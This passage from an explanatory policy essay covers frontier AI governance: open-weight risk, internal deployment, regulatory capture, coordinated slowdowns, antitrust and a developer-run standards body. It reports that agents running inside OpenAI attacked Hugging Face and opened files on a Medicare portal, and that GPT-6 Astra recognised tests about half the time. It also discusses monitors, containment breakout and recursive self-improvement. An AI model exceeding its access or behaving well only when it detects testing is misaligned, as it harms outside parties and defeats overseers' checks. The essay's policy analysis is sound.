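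The argument against openness is that attackers get the same benefits. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. On that estimate, sometime between September and November 2026 open models would match the cyber ability that Mythos Preview showed in April. In July, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 still found a gap in cyber ability.

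The lag gives defenders time to use a restricted model to find and fix software flaws before everyone has a similar model. Delaying the release of weights is therefore useful in cybersecurity, where a fix can protect most users. A delay helps much less in biology, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed in six months. An open model that substantially helps beginners make a known biological weapon would be about as dangerous after a delay as before, so developers should not publish its weights until they can remove that ability in a way that survives further training.

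### Models that stay inside the company

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and opened files on the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI. Most release norms would not have applied to them, because system cards and the main state and EU reports are due when a model goes on the market. EU law is unclear on internal use, because an explanatory passage in the AI Act exempts most purely internal uses of general-purpose models but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. California requires summaries of internal risks, but they are not public.

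OpenAI now stages access inside the company as well. An Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it respects its limits, before staff can use it. Use is restricted at first, and the company later makes the model broadly available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypts saved versions of the model, and its monitors can alert a person who can stop the work. It paused any work that did not yet comply. These measures are *practised*, but OpenAI sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has met it.

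If duties begin only at public release, a company can avoid most of them by keeping its most dangerous model for its own use. It would be better for duties to begin when a model above a threshold for severe risk goes into wide use among staff. The developer would tell its home institute the threshold, its conclusion about the model and the date, and give evaluators access within a few weeks. Companies would object that even the date reveals how far ahead they are, which is a fair reason to keep the notice confidential. The institute wouldn't need the training methods or the weights for this proposed notice, and it would know that the model exists before an agent is found in someone else's computers.

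## Company influence, competition law and coordinated slowdowns

Any rule on internal models, like most rules in this field, would rely on advice from the companies that must obey it. This creates a risk of **regulatory capture**, in which an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry more than the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because established firms can use regulation to keep competitors out.

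Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. An official who has never trained a frontier model will ask people who have trained one what a reasonable test looks like, and they will probably describe the one their company already runs. A rule based on that answer would require almost no change at their company, but a rival may need months to comply.

### What the lobbying record shows

In 2022 OpenAI told European officials in a private paper that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted strict rules only for much stronger future models, which is roughly what Altman said. But outsiders couldn't compare what the company asked for in private with its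 public statements until Time published the paper.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, studied the drafting of the EU's code of practice in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). They found that developers got dedicated workshops with the experts writing the code, while civil society groups had much more limited access. This access doesn't prove that developers influenced the code. The final version still requires signatories to give the AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models, and Meta refused to sign it.

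Developers also lobby against each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger ones. Because the industry has no shared position, it could not capture a regulator as a bloc, although a single company still might.

In August, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue (Fortune, 2026). California's law sets such a threshold for its strictest duties. His argument is good for start-ups but weaker for a company just above the threshold, which has to follow rules that suit larger rivals.

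### Keeping advice apart from lobbying

Governments need the companies' knowledge, but they can make it easier to tell expert advice from self-interest. The simplest proposal is for governments to publish every company submission on a draft rule within a month, with hazardous details removed. This would not harm companies that make the same arguments in public and in private.

A second remedy is to hold technical and political discussions separately. Engineers would explain how models and tests work, and policy staff would argue for the rule the company wants, in a different meeting and a different document. Where one document has to do both jobs, it could label each kind of statement. Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, comments on a plan to give outside testers 20 business days with each new model:

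> Outside testers had 8, 11 and 15 business days with our last three models. We estimate that the proposed rule would have delayed all three releases, by between one week and two and a half weeks. We would prefer the rule's 20 days to start when testers receive a near-final version. We have an interest in this rule because we release fewer models than our main competitors, so it would burden us less than them.

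The last line is unusual, but officials would otherwise have to work it out for themselves.

Independent participants also need money, because drafting a standard can take years of unpaid meetings. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in formal standards work. For frontier AI, the funding would also have to cover computing time and model access. It should come from governments or a compulsory levy, because a developer can cancel its grant to an organisation that criticises it.

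Smaller countries also struggle to send experts to AI drafting groups. The UN's climate panel pays for scientists from developing countries to attend its meetings, and AI drafting groups could do the same at little cost. Attending matters most when the first draft is being written, because a Kenyan expert, for example, can then ask for tests in Kiswahili instead of only objecting to the final text.

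### Three proposals to slow down together

The conflict of interest is most obvious when companies propose to manage their own speed. In July 2026, senior staff at several large developers signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they argued that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. They called on governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

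Fist, Khan and colleagues examine the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would first define thresholds for severe risk. A company that crossed one would then have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also warn against any new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

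Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. Pacing, as he uses the word, allows training to continue but gives companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough to confirm that it is. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

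His plan has three steps. First, developers accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes one such limit, a checkpoint tied to what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of ordinary containment would need certification before the developer went further. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones while keeping export controls on chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

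At the time, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had committed to being watched but not to slowing down. In November Amodei partly addressed this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

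Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also names five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. An industry seeking favorable rules would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes broad federal override and any weakening of liability. That counts against the charge of regulatory capture, although Congress could still add both provisions to a bill that Anthropic had helped to start.

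| Proposal | What it asks of companies | What it asks of governments | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Little directly | Support a global effort to slow automated AI development | Depends on what governments agree |
| First essay, September | Admit evaluators; agree on standards and limits | Permit the companies' talks; negotiate with China | Embedded evaluators in democracies; unsolved for China |
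| Second essay, November | Accept audits, evaluators and a waiting period for new models | Put the five principles into law | Auditors, evaluators and a public agency |

### How anyone would check a slowdown

The waiting period is the most specific part of the plan. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. Humans would use the time to study the model before it helps build the next one.

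If AI cut the time for all the other steps in building a model to almost nothing, a 14-day wait would still allow a chain of about 26 models a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four. The rule limits the number of models in the chain but not how much each improves on the last, so a developer could respond with fewer, larger improvements.

An embedded evaluator could check the wait by comparing the date a model finished training with the logs of which models worked on which research. Defining the terms is harder. Safety research overlaps with work that makes models more useful, so the exception could become very wide. A developer could also keep training one model and claim that it had never finished a new one. The law would need to specify how much extra training counts as creating a new model.

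Limiting overall progress would require a way to measure it. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and suggested using this measure to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and measure in the same way. An evaluator could arrange that with a hidden text, but perplexity would still miss abilities that a model gains in later training, such as carrying out long hacking tasks. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

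Certification depends on tests, but a model may recognise when it is being tested. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a certificate for good behaviour is little evidence of how it will behave in use.

Checking whether China was complying would be harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Negotiators faced the same difficulty in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out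 underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. An agreement with Beijing should likewise begin by covering activities that leave evidence outside the data centre, such as attacks on foreign computers. Better verification tools might later make limits on training enforceable.

### Trump, Beijing and Zuckerberg

Within days of the first essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer, from Stigler's theory, is that leaders may welcome a rule that costs their rivals more. This is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's preferred rules, but it doesn't make the danger a hoax, and OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face. Trump's other argument, "whoever wins AI, wins", is about China, and it is hard to answer until someone can verify a slowdown in Chinese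 AI development.

Chinese state media objected that the plan would hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's remark that a framework excluding China "is not quite global". The essay gives Beijing reason for suspicion by asking China to cooperate on safety while calling for tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a limit on the pace of AI development that makes that lead permanent. It is unclear from China Daily's complaint whether Beijing would accept outside checks if it were included.

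In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied the industry doesn't need a joint slowdown and had pointed out that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that one company can act alone, but it is weaker evidence that all of them will, because companies lose customers while they wait and OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to follow a less careful rival. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposals, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Hassabis had not promised to limit releases, so Google broke no commitment, but general support for pacing evidently doesn't slow companies down.

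Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies and could threaten open models. Amodei now warns against treating self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which puts him closer to Karpf than the first essay suggested.

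### What competing developers may agree

Even if every developer wanted to slow down, competition law might stop them from agreeing to. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing information about a security flaw is usually safe, because each company remains free to decide what to build, when to sell it and at what price. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay a product carries more legal risk, because customers wait longer for something better and no competitor is left to offer it sooner.

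| What developers do together | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of a flaw or jailbreak | Low | Each still makes its own commercial decisions |
| Write a voluntary test method or define an incident | Low, if outsiders can take part and use it | It could otherwise shut out competitors |
| Ask lawmakers for a speed limit | Low | US law protects such requests, even self-interested ones |
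| Agree on thresholds at which everyone would halt | Uncertain | It depends on how far each company still decides for itself |
| Exchange secret release dates | High | Each can relax if it knows the others are not close |
| Delay a model or limit training by agreement | High | It directly limits what customers can buy |
| Refuse to deal with a company that won't join | High | It is a boycott by competitors |

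Good intentions are a weak defence in competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement to hold back technical progress was illegal even though the companies had not fixed prices.

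### The lawsuit and the waiver

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies agreed to slow development, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this would give subscribers less for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that closely resembles the 1978 ruling.

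The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, ETV Bharat reports. They cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. The hard part will be proving an agreement. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators, but he named no limit or date, and OpenAI could let evaluators in without anyone else's consent. Public support from several executives for the same idea is weak evidence of a deal, unless the court finds something more specific in private messages.

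Amodei anticipated the competition law problem in his essay and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if officials took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. They may both be right about different activities. Developers can probably write common tests or admit evaluators under existing law, but agreeing on a shared limit on progress is legally much riskier.

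The Justice Department doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the waiver or the lawsuit. Companies can describe a plan to it and ask whether it would sue, but a favourable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented this case. Only a law can protect companies from customers' lawsuits. Congress could pass a narrow exemption, and an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, may help. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence in antitrust cases. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow AI would need the support of an administration that opposes slowing AI, and the defence would not apply in Europe. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it can't provide an exemption.

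Until the law changes, a developer can slow down alone, publish its reasons and ask for a law that covers everyone. Anthropic's six-week delay fits this pattern.

### A standards body run by developers

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They don't appear to have announced its founding by early December, so it remains a proposal.

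The companies' model is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. But brokers who deal with the public have to join it by law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. In an AI version without government oversight, developers could stay out or leave when a rule became expensive, and nobody could overrule the founders if they wrote standards to suit themselves.

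An AI body that certifies models could also run into competition law. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust case against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to two outside dealers without explaining why. The Court gave great weight to the fact that the SEC had no power to review that decision. An AI body that refused to certify a competitor's model could face a similar claim.

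The founders could reduce both problems by giving independent members a board majority, publishing draft rules and votes, and letting an outside panel hear appeals. They should also leave decisions about the pace of development to governments. Developers in Europe and Asia would need a say before the first rules are final, because American customers may come to expect every supplier to comply.
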